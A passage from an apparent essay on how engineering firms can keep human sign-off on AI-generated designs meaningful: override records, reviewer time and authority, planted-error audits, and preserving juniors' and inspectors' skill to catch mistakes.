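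| Signed | Engineer in responsible charge, and a second engineer who reviewed the override |

Another engineer could disagree with this override on specific grounds, for example that the layer might run between the two boreholes. The settlement readings will show within weeks whether the decision is going wrong.

Saving the model's output is as important as recording its version number. A language model's answers can vary between runs, as Claude Opus 5's did on the impossible problems, so an investigator who reruns one may not get the answer the engineer saw. Firms should also save outputs that show no defects, since these may be the only evidence that a model missed one. For a screening of 1,000 bridges, one record of the procedure and a short entry for each override would be enough.

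### The reviewer who cannot refuse

Wilson and colleagues object that "human in the loop" has become a reassuring phrase that reveals little about what the human does. They call this "humanwashing". They also cite Green's argument that rules requiring human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. If a firm used an engineer's sign-off in this way, her seal would make her take the blame without making the structures any safer.

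Suppose a firm gives an engineer 40 computer-generated designs to seal each week. That leaves her an hour for each, but a proper independent check takes four hours, so she can check only ten. Even if she catches every error in those ten, on average three-quarters of the dangerous designs will go out under her seal. For her seal to truthfully show that she had checked a design, the firm would have to give her only ten a week or assign three more engineers to share the work.

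A reviewer does add safety if she has the time, authority and information to refuse. The time she needs can be worked out as above. Authority means that she can stop the work without a manager's permission. Nobody used that authority at Miami, even though the cracks were in plain view. She also needs to know the model's inputs, range of validity and known failures as well as its answer. It also helps if the work waits for her approval. Wilson and colleagues distinguish systems that wait for approval from those that act unless someone halts them. With the second kind, a busy reviewer approves everything by default.

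A firm can check whether the engineer who signs off a model's outputs reviews them properly and has the authority to refuse them. If she has refused none in a year, the model may have been right every time, or she may have been signing without looking. The firm can find out which by planting errors and seeing whether she catches them. If she has refused some, the firm should also check whether managers upheld her refusals. If they reversed most of them, she has little real authority.

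Wilson and colleagues' second criticism is harder to answer. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that where AI outperformed people working alone, adding a person made the results worse. On such tasks, even a conscientious reviewer with plenty of time could do harm by changing correct answers. Licensing law nevertheless expects the engineer to exercise her own judgement. The law and the finding can be reconciled if she uses that judgement to determine where the firm may use the model, how it audits the results and which cases she decides without the model, and otherwise leaves the model's answers alone. NSPE's definition of responsible charge emphasises personal involvement from conception to completion, so it fits this arrangement poorly, and boards may eventually have to revise it.

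### Keeping the skill to check

All of this assumes that engineers can tell when a model is wrong. Rustell worries that fewer will be able to, because juniors learn judgement from routine work that models are taking over, such as checking calculations and reviewing drawings under an experienced engineer. On this argument, someone who has never checked a retaining wall by hand will struggle to spot a subtle error in one that AI designed.

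The argument is plausible, but Rustell offers no measurements, and nobody seems to have tracked engineers' skills as models took over their routine checks. The falling override rate in radiology doesn't settle the question either, because only testing radiologists without the tool would show whether their ability to find clots had changed.

It is also unclear how much judgement engineers ever learned from routine checking. Experience did not help the Purdue inspectors, who had probably seen few real cracks, and it may not help engineers who check calculations but rarely see errors. Suppose a graduate checks three designs a week for four years, about 600 in all, and one in 20 contains a serious error. She sees 30 errors. If a model removes 90% of them before the designs reach her, she sees three. She does the same amount of checking but gets a tenth of the practice at finding mistakes, and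 may come to expect none.

Rustell suggests that graduates do some checks by hand before they see the model's answer. This also protects them from anchoring on that answer and gives the firm an independent estimate to compare with it. Hand checks take time, but graduates need not do them for every design. A graduate who checks one design in five this way will have about 30 comparisons by the end of a year, enough to show whether she is improving, provided a senior engineer establishes the right answer where hers differs from the model's.

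Rustell also suggests that juniors explain why an AI output is correct. But people who know that an answer is supposed to be right can usually find reasons for it. It would be better to give juniors a mixture of sound and faulty outputs and ask which are which. The faulty ones can come from the firm's own past mistakes, and the juniors should learn the answers the same day.

The equivalent for inspectors is a regular test, without the detector, on specimens with known defects. Campbell and colleagues recommended a practical test for new inspectors, and repeating it would show whether inspectors who work with a detector are getting worse at finding defects without one. One inspector's scores are too imprecise to show this. If she finds 65% of 70 cracks one year and 55% of another 70 the next, the 10-point fall has a standard error of about 8 points and could easily be due to chance. If 20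 inspectors take both tests and their average falls by the same amount, the standard error is below 2 points and the loss is almost certainly real, as long as the two sets of cracks are equally hard to find. The owner could then have inspectors search part of each bridge without the detector and test them again a year later.
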